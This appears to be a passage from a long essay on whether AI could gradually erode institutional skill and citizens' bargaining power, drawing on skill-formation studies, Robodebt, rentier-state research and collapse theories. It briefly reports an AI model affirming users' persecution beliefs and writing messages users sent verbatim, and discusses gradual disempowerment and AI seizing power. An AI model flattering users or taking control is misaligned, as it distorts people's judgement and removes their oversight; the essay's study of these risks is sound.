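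Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews this research and finds effects ranging from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. The best evidence that design matters is a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics pupils, because it assigned the kind of help each pupil got at random. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower than the control group on an exam without AI, while those whose chatbot gave hints showed no detectable loss. Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim about whole populations.

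### Professionals over months and years

A few studies follow people for longer. In one trial, some of the 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms got AI for three months and the others didn't. The newsletter The Signal reports that the lawyers with AI did better by 0.32 standard deviations on a final task, even though they did that task without it. The advantage came from senior lawyers. Junior lawyers who had been given AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either well or badly. AI may have helped some of them learn, while others relied on it instead of learning. The trial's design, published in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, mentions Google's goals for acquiring users, so Google had a commercial interest in the trial.

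In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, most programmers with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. He found no significant slowdown among those who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Exams without AI may select people who have kept practising, though such people may also have been better to begin with.

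The most-discussed study of professionals comes from Poland, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI to spot bowel growths during colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they still did without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 22.4 per cent of the time, down from 28.4 per cent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and that other measures of detection didn't decline significantly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

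A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of procedures before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Their rates before and afterwards did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3 per cent before and 27.2 per cent afterwards.

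Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial is also too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better.

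The evidence so far that experienced professionals lose old skills is weak, but there is much better evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them. Beginners also matter more to an institution's future. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI's productivity gains come mainly from experts who formed their judgement before AI existed, and that firms are hiring fewer of the juniors who would have replaced them.

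An institution could lose its skill this way even if no individual forgot anything. Suppose an office has 100 experienced officials, four retire each year, and it stops recruiting because AI does the junior work. After 15 years it has 40 left. Suppose also that a recruit needs ten years to become an expert. If the office notices a problem at that point and starts recruiting, its first new experts will be ready in year 25, when the last original officials retire. Until then, the office's results might show no sign of trouble.

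### Which skills matter for control

People can lose many skills without losing control of anything. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The paper counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. By this standard, officials lose little if they can no longer add up a column of figures, but they lose the ability to correct a wrong decision if they can no longer tell that it is wrong.

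The study looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Software rated whether each conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, the AI agreed with users' theories that others were persecuting them. In others, users asked it what to write to a partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. A few later regretted this and felt the messages hadn't really come from them.

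These rates are low, but a small share of a very large number of conversations still affects many people. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this might reflect a change in who submitted ratings. Users also rated such conversations more favorably than average, so training an AI to please users could make the problem worse.

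The results provide little direct evidence about institutions. The problem was most common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they couldn't see what users did next. Still, if people like having their judgement replaced, an institution can't rely on its staff to complain when it happens.

### Robodebt and the errors an agency stopped seeing

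Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a public agency can lose the ability to correct itself. The scheme was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, and it used simple arithmetic, with no AI.

Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as income in every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The yearly total is A$26,000, so the software would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight. It would then treat the student as having hidden income throughout the months on benefits and owing money.

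Before Robodebt, officials also used averaging, but they checked doubtful cases, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that the calculation was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. This let the government go from starting about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week, but it also meant that no official compared the calculation with the facts. If somebody didn't reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the software used the averaged figure, and nothing in the result distinguished a mistake from a real debt.

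The government received other warnings but didn't change the scheme. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts to be calculated this way. Staff who handled the cases objected. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal overturned individual debts, but the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. The government neither appealed them nor changed its method. The scheme ended after a court case in 2019, in which the government conceded that a debt was unlawful. The government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people.

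A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and that some officials had misled others about the scheme's legality. Automation was only part of the cause, since people in the government knew enough to stop the scheme. But automation extended a false assumption from a limited number of cases, which officials had looked at individually, to hundreds of thousands. Hartzog and Silbey cite a similar failure in the Netherlands, where an automated system falsely accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud.

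Australians corrected the mistake through lawyers, journalists and courts, so self-government worked, though it took four years. They could do so because averaging is easy to explain to a judge, whereas an AI system's reasoning might be hard to explain. But a capable AI system asked to check the scheme might have noticed the problem at once, as the lawyers did, though this would have helped only if somebody had been willing to act on its answer.

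### Why measures of state capacity can't yet show an effect

If AI is weakening institutions in general, measures of state capacity should eventually fall. Some of these measures come from V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, which asks several experts on each country questions such as how impartially its officials apply the law. It then adjusts for some experts being stricter than others. The World Bank's index of government effectiveness combines expert ratings with surveys of businesses and households.

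Other researchers treat capacity as something they can't observe directly and infer it from its effects. In a simple version of this latent-variable method,

x = a + b × C + e

where x is an indicator such as tax revenue, C is the country's unknown capacity and e is error. The constants a and b describe how the indicator relates to capacity. A computer estimates all of these together for many countries and indicators, and gives more weight to indicators that follow capacity closely. Hanson and Sigman produced their estimates with a method of this kind, which also yields a margin of error for each country.

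Their series ends in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The World Bank's series continues, but for most of its history the Bank has set the world average to zero each year, so it can show a country's position relative to others but not whether governments everywhere are getting better or worse. The American score fell from about 1.5 in 2019 to about 1.2 in 2023, on a scale that runs roughly from −2.5 to 2.5. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT's release, and the margin of error in a single year is about as large as the fall.

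Newer data alone won't settle the question. Governments adopted AI at about the time they were dealing with the aftermath of a pandemic, higher debt and, in the United States, large cuts to the civil service. As with the American courts, there is no similar group without AI to compare them with. Experts may also lower a country's rating because they dislike its leaders, or raise it because they have read about its new technology.

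These indices also measure what a government delivers using whatever tools it has. Fan describes the same problem in education, where records of AI use show how good the finished work is but not what the person could do alone. A tax office that used AI to collect all the tax it was owed would score well even if nobody on its staff could check an assessment. While it was running, Robodebt might also have improved a score, since it found more debts with fewer staff.

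Researchers could learn more from individual offices. If a government introduced an AI system in some regional offices a year before others, researchers could compare the two groups. Each year, the offices could also ask their staff to decide a random sample of cases without AI, and have independent experts grade the decisions. A decline in those grades would be direct evidence of lost skill, and it would appear while the office still employed people who could teach the others.

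## What happens when rulers no longer need the people they rule

Even a well-informed public can correct its government only if the government has a reason to give way. Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason has been that governments need people's taxes, work and military service. Their forecast assumes this was true in the past, but political scientists have argued about that for decades.

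### Taxes and soldiers in exchange for rights

The best-known version of the argument comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly. *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) argues that European rulers mainly wanted to win wars, and built states and conceded rights largely as a side effect. As armies grew and guns spread, war became too expensive for a king to fund from his own estates. He had to tax his subjects, who hid their goods, rioted or refused to pay. He could send troops to collect the money, which was expensive, or he could bargain. In return for paying, subjects got assemblies that had to approve new taxes and courts that heard their complaints, which they could then use to demand more.

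England is a good example. In 1215 barons who had paid for years of royal wars made King John accept Magna Carta, which limited his power to raise money without consent. After 1689 Parliament approved the army for only about a year at a time, so the king had to keep calling Parliament. Military service sometimes had a similar effect. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

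A simple calculation shows what the argument implies. Let T be the revenue that citizens provide, w the share of it they could withhold through evasion, strikes or revolt, and C the cost to the ruler of granting a right. A ruler who cares only about revenue grants the right if

w × T > C

Suppose citizens provide 90 units of revenue and could withhold 30 per cent, or 27 units. The ruler will grant them a right that costs 10 units. If other income replaces most of their taxes and they provide only 20 units, they can withhold just 6, and the ruler will refuse. The ruler's decision changes when citizens provide about 33 units. Their contribution could therefore fall by almost two-thirds with no effect on their rights, but a small further fall would make those rights cost the ruler more than citizens could withhold.

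It also matters whether the new income replaces taxes or adds to them. If citizens still pay 90 units and oil brings in another 300, they can withhold as much as before, but the ruler loses only 7 per cent of his income.

### When need brings no rights

Rulers have often taken taxes and soldiers without giving much in return. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814 but had no national parliament until 1848, and until 1918 its voting system gave rich taxpayers' votes far more weight than everyone else's. Russia began conscripting men of all classes in 1874 but did not elect a national parliament until 1906. Tilly's theory allows for such cases, because he thought rulers relied on landlords and force where they had few rich merchants to bargain with.

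The need for workers has also had opposite effects. The Black Death killed as much as half of Europe's population and hastened the end of feudalism, as Wismayer notes in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp in the magazine Noema (November 2025). In western Europe, peasants could often leave a lord who treated them badly. But in much of eastern Europe, lords short of labour tied peasants to the land over the following centuries. A landowner who badly needs workers has more reason to treat them well but also more reason to stop them leaving, so being needed helps people only if they can refuse or go elsewhere.

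The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, went further in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that countries which educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and economies. The history of schooling supports only part of this, because rulers also had reasons to educate people without sharing power with them. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that most countries had expanded primary schooling well before they became democracies, often to make the population more obedient.

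Retired people also pose a difficulty for the bargaining argument. They do little paid work, don't serve in the army and often receive more from the state than they pay in taxes, yet democratic governments are careful not to upset them. Their votes protect them, and so does the fact that younger people expect to retire. A defender of the argument could reply that governments respect elections only because they need the working population to accept the result. This reply is untested, because no democracy has yet had to manage without a working population.

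### Oil and democracy

Rentier states funded by oil are the nearest thing to a test. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to have lower democracy scores five years later, after allowing for their income, religion and earlier score, among other things. This was also true outside the Middle East.

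Ross suggested three reasons. Low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for accountability, oil money pays for police and soldiers, and an economy can grow on oil without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012) he added that the pattern was recent. Until about 1980, oil producers were roughly as likely to be democracies as other countries. Many dictatorships without oil then became democratic, while most of those with oil did not.

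Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways that a comparison between countries can't remove, and that a badly governed country may depend on oil because its government has ruined every other industry. They therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, and tested whether each became less democratic as its income from oil, gas or minerals rose. They also compared producers with countries in the same region that had few such resources, to estimate how democratic the producers would have been without that income. They found no general link between resource income and dictatorship, and several tests suggested that the income had helped democracy.

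In Chile, a large windfall did not bring dictatorship. By 1900 nitrate and iodine provided half of the government's revenue, yet Chile had an elected congress powerful enough to bring down cabinets. But the money let the government expand without taxing the rich or confronting the country's great inequality.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so oil gave governments less independence from their citizens, but in the 1970s many governments nationalised the industry. This is a good answer, because the theory concerns money that a government controls. But it means the evidence for the theory comes from a few decades, and Middle Eastern oil states strongly influence the result.

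In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes also looked at changes within countries, but their results suggest a narrower effect. They found that oil helps a dictatorship survive mainly by protecting it from rival dictators, probably because it pays for a larger military, which deters coups. They did not find that oil made democratisation less likely.

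Oil probably helps dictators stay in power. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies, the outcome that writers on AI fear. Venezuela, the usual example, was a democracy for four decades while it depended on oil.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is the best-known extension of this argument to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect governments to invest less in citizens once AI supplies most government revenue. They apply the same reasoning to companies, such as technology firms that offer staff free laundry to keep competitors from hiring them.

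If AI could do most valuable work, a company or government would gain more from a new data centre than from a new school. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors first and then replace more senior staff level by level. This could happen without any ill will toward the public, because investing in people would no longer be profitable.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans as a whole could lose influence, but the intelligence curse could happen while a small group of humans stays in charge. Drago and Laine want to prevent it by reducing the risk of AI catastrophes without putting AI under central control, by building AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and by strengthening democratic institutions while people still have bargaining power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) also considers a future in which AI concentrates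 the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he presents it as an unlikely extreme. He thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

A common answer to Drago and Laine is that Norway has oil and is still a prosperous democracy. People often credit its good institutions and contrast it with Congo. One reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* doubted that this comparison is good evidence, because the two countries differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of institutions.

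### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway had parliamentary government by 1884 and universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and puts the proceeds into a national fund. Since 2001 a rule has limited how much of the fund governments should spend each year. Norway at least shows that strong institutions can survive a very large windfall. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel 2026) also cites Norway against the claim that oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing, but that claim is about an economic version of the resource curse and has little bearing on who controls the government.

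But Norway's government still needs its people, so Norway does not show what happens when that need ends. Most Norwegian adults work and pay substantial taxes, and the fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, so T in the calculation above is still large.

The Gulf monarchies are a closer test. Saudi Arabia and Oman both give their citizens free schooling and health care, and both employ many of them. *Position*, the paper that proposes a tax on AI use, is wrong to claim that most citizens of these two states live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them.

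Oman's history suggests why. It began exporting oil in 1967, but Sultan Said bin Taimur spent little of the money on his subjects. In 1970 the country had only three modern schools, and rebels controlled much of the south. That year his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help, then built schools, hospitals and roads while the army fought the rebels. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah similarly announced benefits worth about $130 billion, along with 60,000 new security jobs. Both rulers needed to keep their subjects from rebelling, even though they didn't need their taxes.

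None of this gave citizens control. Kuwait came closest, with an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws. The emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years, and Kuwaitis kept receiving their state salaries and subsidies. The Gulf is therefore better evidence that people a state doesn't need can live well without self-government than that they will end up destitute. The payments may not last, though. If rulers make them mainly to prevent unrest, they will have less reason to continue once AI surveillance can prevent it more cheaply.

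The situation of foreign workers in the Gulf doesn't fit the simple version of the bargaining argument. They make up around nine-tenths of the workforce in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and both economies would stop without them. Yet they have far fewer rights than citizens, because employers can replace them individually and governments can deport them. If AI makes individual workers in other countries easy to replace, they could lose their bargaining power in the same way long before AI does all the work.

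### Why AI revenue may not resemble oil revenue

AI profits, unlike an oil field, can probably leave the country, according to *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025). It adds that countries with AI laboratories or large data centres can capture more of those profits than countries that import AI services. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI companies may move to avoid a tax or lobby to shape it in their favour. Legislators would also struggle to define what they are taxing, because a broad definition of AI would cover harmless activities and a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

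Many governments might therefore never become rentier states. They would lose the taxes on wages and get little in return. As in the intelligence curse, their citizens would have less to withhold, but the governments would also be poor. These countries would lose fiscal capacity as well as self-government, and their governments might end up depending on foreign AI companies much as they once depended on taxpayers.

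AI may also yield less profit to capture than oil does. A country with cheap oil can live on it for decades, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors. If competition is strong, most of the gains will go to customers as lower prices. This would make people richer, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power they had as workers.

### Kemp on extraction and fragility

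Tilly's rulers bargain because force is expensive. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp asks when force becomes cheap enough to build a state on. He thinks this depends on three conditions, which he calls "Goliath fuels":

- Lootable resources are goods that a ruler can see, seize and store. Grain is his main example, because it ripens at a known time and keeps well.
- Monopolisable weapons are ones that a small group can keep for itself. Bronze weapons needed scarce metals and skilled smiths, whereas anybody could make a flint blade.
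- Caged land is territory that people can't easily leave, because of deserts, seas, hostile neighbours or walls.

A ruler who has all three can take a share of what people produce, use it to pay armed men, and send them to take more. According to Kemp, this also makes the state fragile. As wealth and power concentrate, members of the elite compete for status and fight wars for prestige. They make decisions that protect their own position, so they handle droughts and rebellions badly. Ordinary people see little reason to defend the state and may be better off when it falls.

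Kemp's evidence includes Çatalhöyük, a very large early settlement in what is now Turkey. For about a thousand years its houses were of similar size, and men and women ate the same food. A standard measure of inequality then doubled within three centuries, and people had abandoned the site a few centuries later. Kemp finds signs of rising inequality before many other collapses. But to show that inequality caused them, he would need to know how often it rose without a collapse. Çatalhöyük also had no state, so it is weak evidence about rulers.

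*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) uses a simulation to show how concentrated power could bring down a state that looks strong. In each round, several factions decide whether to stay in the state. Those that stay contribute their resources to a common pool, which the state divides according to each faction's power. Factions that receive more become more powerful and receive still more in the next round. A faction that leaves incurs a penalty but improves its political standing. The simulated state is least stable when its leading faction is strongest, because the weaker factions then get so little that one departure, by shrinking the pool, makes it worthwhile for others to leave too.

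Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test their model against. They varied its settings and found that sudden collapse occurred under most of them, and they chose historical examples that fit, such as the break-up of Alexander's empire after his death in 323 BC. The model is still useful for thinking about AI because its chain reaction depends on each departure making the remaining factions poorer. A leader with a large income from AI could make up the losses and pay the others to stay.

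Kemp thinks all three conditions are now present worldwide. Data has become a lootable resource, autonomous drones and nuclear weapons are easy for a few to monopolise, and mass surveillance makes it harder to escape. He calls one possible future the "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. In *From Rome to Right Now*, an El Podcast interview, he says AI accelerates arms races, surveillance and economic extraction.

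His theory supports two different predictions about how long a Silicon Goliath would last. If extraction makes states fragile because people rebel, leave or stop cooperating, AI could make an exploitative state much more durable. If it does so because rulers fight one another and make bad decisions, such a state would be as fragile as earlier ones, and its weapons would make its fall more dangerous.

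### What Kemp's reviewers dispute

In *Remember David*, a review republished by Resilience, the British writer and smallholder Smaje (2026) admires Kemp's framework but rejects the importance he gives to grain. Kemp follows the anthropologist James Scott, who argued that states tax grain easily while people can hide root crops in the ground. Smaje points out that potatoes gave the nineteenth-century Irish no such escape, and that states have long taxed land and people without needing to see the harvest. He thinks grain mattered because it fed dense populations. If he is right, states grew where there were many people to rule, and the dependence of states on people matters even more than Kemp's account suggests.

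Smaje's main objection is that Kemp explains rule almost entirely by rational calculation, as though kings were only bandits and their subjects always wanted to escape. The same objection applies to Tilly's bargain and to the intelligence curse. Subjects have often believed in their rulers, and rulers have sometimes felt bound by law or religion. If officials respect rights partly because they think they should, those rights could outlast the need for taxpayers. But belief might only delay the loss of rights, since a new generation of officials could grow up without any practical reason to keep that belief.

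In *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), the economist Paul Seabright calls the three conditions a compelling insight but argues that Kemp contradicts himself. Kemp holds that people are naturally peaceful and need training before they will kill. Seabright says this ignores a great deal of evidence, and that it would be surprising if reluctant killers had built so many violent states. The disagreement matters for AI because it concerns how much people have been protected by soldiers' unwillingness to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove a strong restraint on rulers if Kemp is right about human nature, and a weaker one if Seabright is right.

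Reviewers also doubt Kemp's remedies, which include citizens' juries chosen by lottery and a $10 million limit on personal wealth. Seabright thinks they feel utopian. Another reviewer, writing in August 2026, praises the book's account of elites but complains that Kemp offers no way forward.

### Kings and aristocrats who kept their titles

Duvenaud uses the history of monarchs and aristocrats to answer the objection that people would be safe because they would legally own the AI systems. He told Wiblin that kings once had nearly absolute power but ended up as figureheads with a small share of the country's wealth. English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see industry growing, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Similarly, people might still own an enormous machine economy but have no part in running it.

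The aristocrats did better financially than he suggests. Many British landowners made fortunes from coal under their estates or from land in growing cities. Their incomes suffered most from the 1870s onward, when cheap imported grain lowered farm rents. Their political decline supports his argument more clearly. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to permanently block laws, after the government threatened to create enough new lords to outvote the existing ones. There was no revolution, and the lords kept their titles.

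The history of the monarchy is more violent than the analogy suggests, as critics who cite Charles I and James II have objected. France also executed Louis XVI, and later British kings had good reason to give up power without a fight. The parallel would be AI systems seizing a few countries by force, after which the rest surrendered peacefully.

Revolution stopped British kings from ruling against Parliament, but they lost more power afterwards without another revolution. No monarch has refused to approve a bill since Queen Anne in 1708. William IV dismissed a government in 1834 and had to take the same prime minister back within five months. In 1760 George III handed the income from the crown's lands to the state in return for a fixed yearly allowance. He still lived in palaces, but Parliament controlled more of his money. A citizen who exchanged wages for a state income would be in a similar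 position, with much less influence.

The comparison is incomplete, because kings lost power to people who wanted it. Merchants, lawyers and members of Parliament had their own interests and could organise to pursue them. AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted would have no such ambitions, so power would pass to the people who directed them. Humanity as a whole would lose power as the kings did only if AI systems had goals of their own, or if competition left the people in charge with no real choices. Duvenaud expects the second, because he thinks any party that wins an election will face so much competitive pressure that it will have to disempower the population.

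### The limit that AI could remove

Past rulers who mistreated their people risked losing the taxes, work and obedience they relied on. Late Roman farmers abandoned their land, and the state lost revenue it needed for its army. Even oil states have faced this risk, as Iran's revolution showed.

The economist Hossein Mahdavy popularized the idea of the rentier state in 1970 with a study of Iran, whose shah seemed to depend very little on taxpayers. But the shah still depended on oil workers and soldiers. When the oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million within weeks. The monarchy fell on 11 February 1979, the day the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. If machines had run the oil fields and guarded the streets, neither the strike nor the commanders' decision could have had the same effect.

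Duvenaud thinks governments would also have new reasons for repression. Today most protesters have to go back to work. He argues that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no jobs, they could protest full-time with AI's help, and a state that allowed this might not survive. The state would also no longer need people to move around freely for work. People who all lived on payments from a fixed public budget might even support restrictions on one another, since any gain for one group would reduce what was left for others. He concedes that they could instead campaign together for larger payments. He also accepts Wiblin's point that, in Duvenaud's scenario, people would lose their freedom because they had become so effective at protesting. The outcome would therefore depend on whether AI strengthened protesters or the police first.

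Rulers who relied on AI could still lose a war, or rivals could seize the AI systems that kept them in power. An enemy could also cut off the chips, electricity and spare parts those systems would need. But the public would be no better able to control a rival who took over the same systems, and if the systems stopped working, people who relied on them for food and medicine would suffer first. By contrast, when the Western Roman Empire and Somalia's dictatorship fell, many of the people they had ruled could still grow food and govern themselves locally.

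How much of the old limit on rulers survives depends on which jobs machines still can't do. Iran's oil workers were a small part of the workforce, but their strike crippled the government's finances. A state that had automated nine-tenths of its work might be just as vulnerable to the people who did the rest. But those people would have to be hard to replace and willing to take risks for everyone else, and a government that depended on so few could afford to pay them very well.

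## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Iran's oil workers, Rome's taxpayers and China's failed examination candidates are evidence about AI only if their societies are comparable, in the ways that matter, to a state that runs on AI. Philosophers who study analogy have explained why a list of resemblances proves very little. The late Roman Empire and a rich modern country, for example, share heavy public spending, resentful taxpayers and rivalry at the top.

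### What makes an analogy strong

Arguing from analogy means inferring that a feature of one case probably also belongs to another because the two are alike in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a weak example from 1785. Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. The similarities were real, but Reid had no evidence that any of them produces life.

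In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard. The features two cases share must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that cause. Physicists once developed a theory of heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid. They later discovered that the total amount of heat, unlike that of a fluid, can change as it flows, so the analogy fails Hesse's test.

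Paul Bartha loosened this standard in 2010. He requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the inferred one, but the connection can be either a cause or a strong correlation. The new case must also have no critical difference that would prevent the same connection. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. For example, Rome's lack of electricity hardly matters to a claim about rivalry among senators but matters a great deal to one about the cost of administration.

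An extra similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. This argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because the planet was warmer then and cold works against life. Rome had a large administration, as modern states do. If Huntington is right that complex institutions cope better with crises, this similarity is a reason to expect modern states to survive.

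Even a good analogy may only give a reason to test an idea. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. Similarly, the history of collapse could at best suggest hypotheses about AI, which studies of AI's actual effects would then have to test.

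### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument from past collapses to AI looks like this:

1. Slow internal processes have left past societies unable to govern themselves.
2. Historians know which processes did this and how. They are the rising cost of complexity, rivalry within the elite, institutional decay, and rulers' independence from the people they rule.
3. AI is starting or strengthening the same processes.
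4. No difference between past and present societies would stop these processes from having the same result.
5. AI could therefore leave a society unable to govern itself, without any sudden takeover.

The phrase "unable to govern themselves" can mean a loss of institutional capacity or a loss of self-government, and the argument works only if the phrase keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means a loss of institutional capacity, the western Roman Empire is a fair example for step 1, but the conclusion isn't what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

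If it means the second, the conclusion is right, but most of the famous collapses are not relevant. The relevant cases include Rome under Augustus, the later Roman towns that could no longer choose their magistrates, Pakistan in 1958 and Kuwait in 2024. These cases are too few and too different from one another to show how often this happens or that one slow process usually causes it.

Step 2 is the weakest by Hesse's standard. Each theory describes a plausible mechanism, but the evidence rarely favors it over rival explanations. The falling silver content of Rome's coins, for example, fits both Tainter's rising costs and exhausted mines. Bartha would accept a strong correlation instead, but the databases record almost nothing about self-government, so they can't show one. Iran in 1978 is one of the clearest causal cases, because we can trace the effects of the strike through the lost revenue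 to the fall of the shah.

Step 3 is partly true already. AI has probably increased the workload of American courts, and beginners learn less when AI does a task for them. But no government yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI, and no army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI. Much of this step is therefore a forecast that history can't support.

The conclusion is only that AI *could* have this effect, so it needs less support than a prediction would. Four theories support it, but they don't count as four separate arguments because some of their evidence overlaps. Tainter and Kemp, for instance, both use Rome as evidence.

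### Faster change and cheaper energy

Step 4 depends on how past societies differ from those now adopting AI, and one difference is speed. The southern Maya cities emptied over about 150 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years AI had solved famous mathematical problems and was probably writing a noticeable share of American lawsuits.

How fast a problem grows matters because governments respond with a delay. Australians, for example, needed four years to stop Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme. Suppose a government takes five years to act on a problem. In that time, the problem will have grown by 7 per cent if it doubles every fifty years, but it will be nearly six times as large if it doubles every two.

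Fast change is also easier to notice. A Roman farmer in 370 AD had probably never known light taxes, but a voter in 2030 will remember how offices worked before AI. On balance, though, speed makes the AI case worse than the historical one, because noticing a problem helps only if institutions can still act in time.

Data centres need electricity, water and chips, but a modern country can build power stations within years, while an agrarian one could add farmland only by clearing or conquering land. This removes much of the pressure on resources that leads to collapse in Tainter's theory, because a state with cheap energy and cheap administrative labour is less likely to run out of reserves.

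The old energy limit also gave people some protection, because a state that ran on its subjects' labour weakened when they left the fields. Industry ended this dependence once, when coal replaced muscle power, but self-government survived and the vote spread in many countries. Factories still needed workers, though. If AI removes that need too, cheap energy will help the state survive, but its citizens will have less bargaining power.

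### More capacity under fewer people's control

Collapse, as in Rome, reduces what a state can do, whereas AI increases it but moves control to whoever owns, supplies or directs the systems. People who depend on public services would therefore fare better under AI than in a collapse, but they would have less power to change those services.

Better parallels for the AI scenarios therefore come from states that stayed strong, such as Rome under Augustus and Kuwait since 2024. In both cases, though, a ruler deliberately took power, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that nobody needs to intend. British monarchs after 1760 are closer in that respect, since they gave up most of their remaining power in small steps. But this parallel is also limited, because each monarch was one person with a secure income, unlike a whole population.

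### One connected world

Separate societies seldom failed for the same reason at the same time. Chichén Itzá flourished as the Maya cities to its south failed, and the eastern Roman Empire survived the fall of the western half. If ten independent states each had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given century, the chance that all ten would fail in it would be one in ten billion. If the ten states instead relied on one AI system with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and failed exactly when it did, the chance that all ten would fail would be 10 per cent.

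Real countries are somewhere between these extremes. They rely on the same chip factories and a few leading AI companies, but they have different laws, armies and voters. Connection also lets them copy reforms that work, but it still makes the AI case worse because a mistake in a widely used system could affect many governments at once. No past society was part of a world this connected, so we can't use the lifespans of ancient states to estimate its failure rate.

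People could also leave a failing state or live on without it, as late Roman farmers and many Somalis did. People can still emigrate, but that offers little escape if most countries adopt similar systems.

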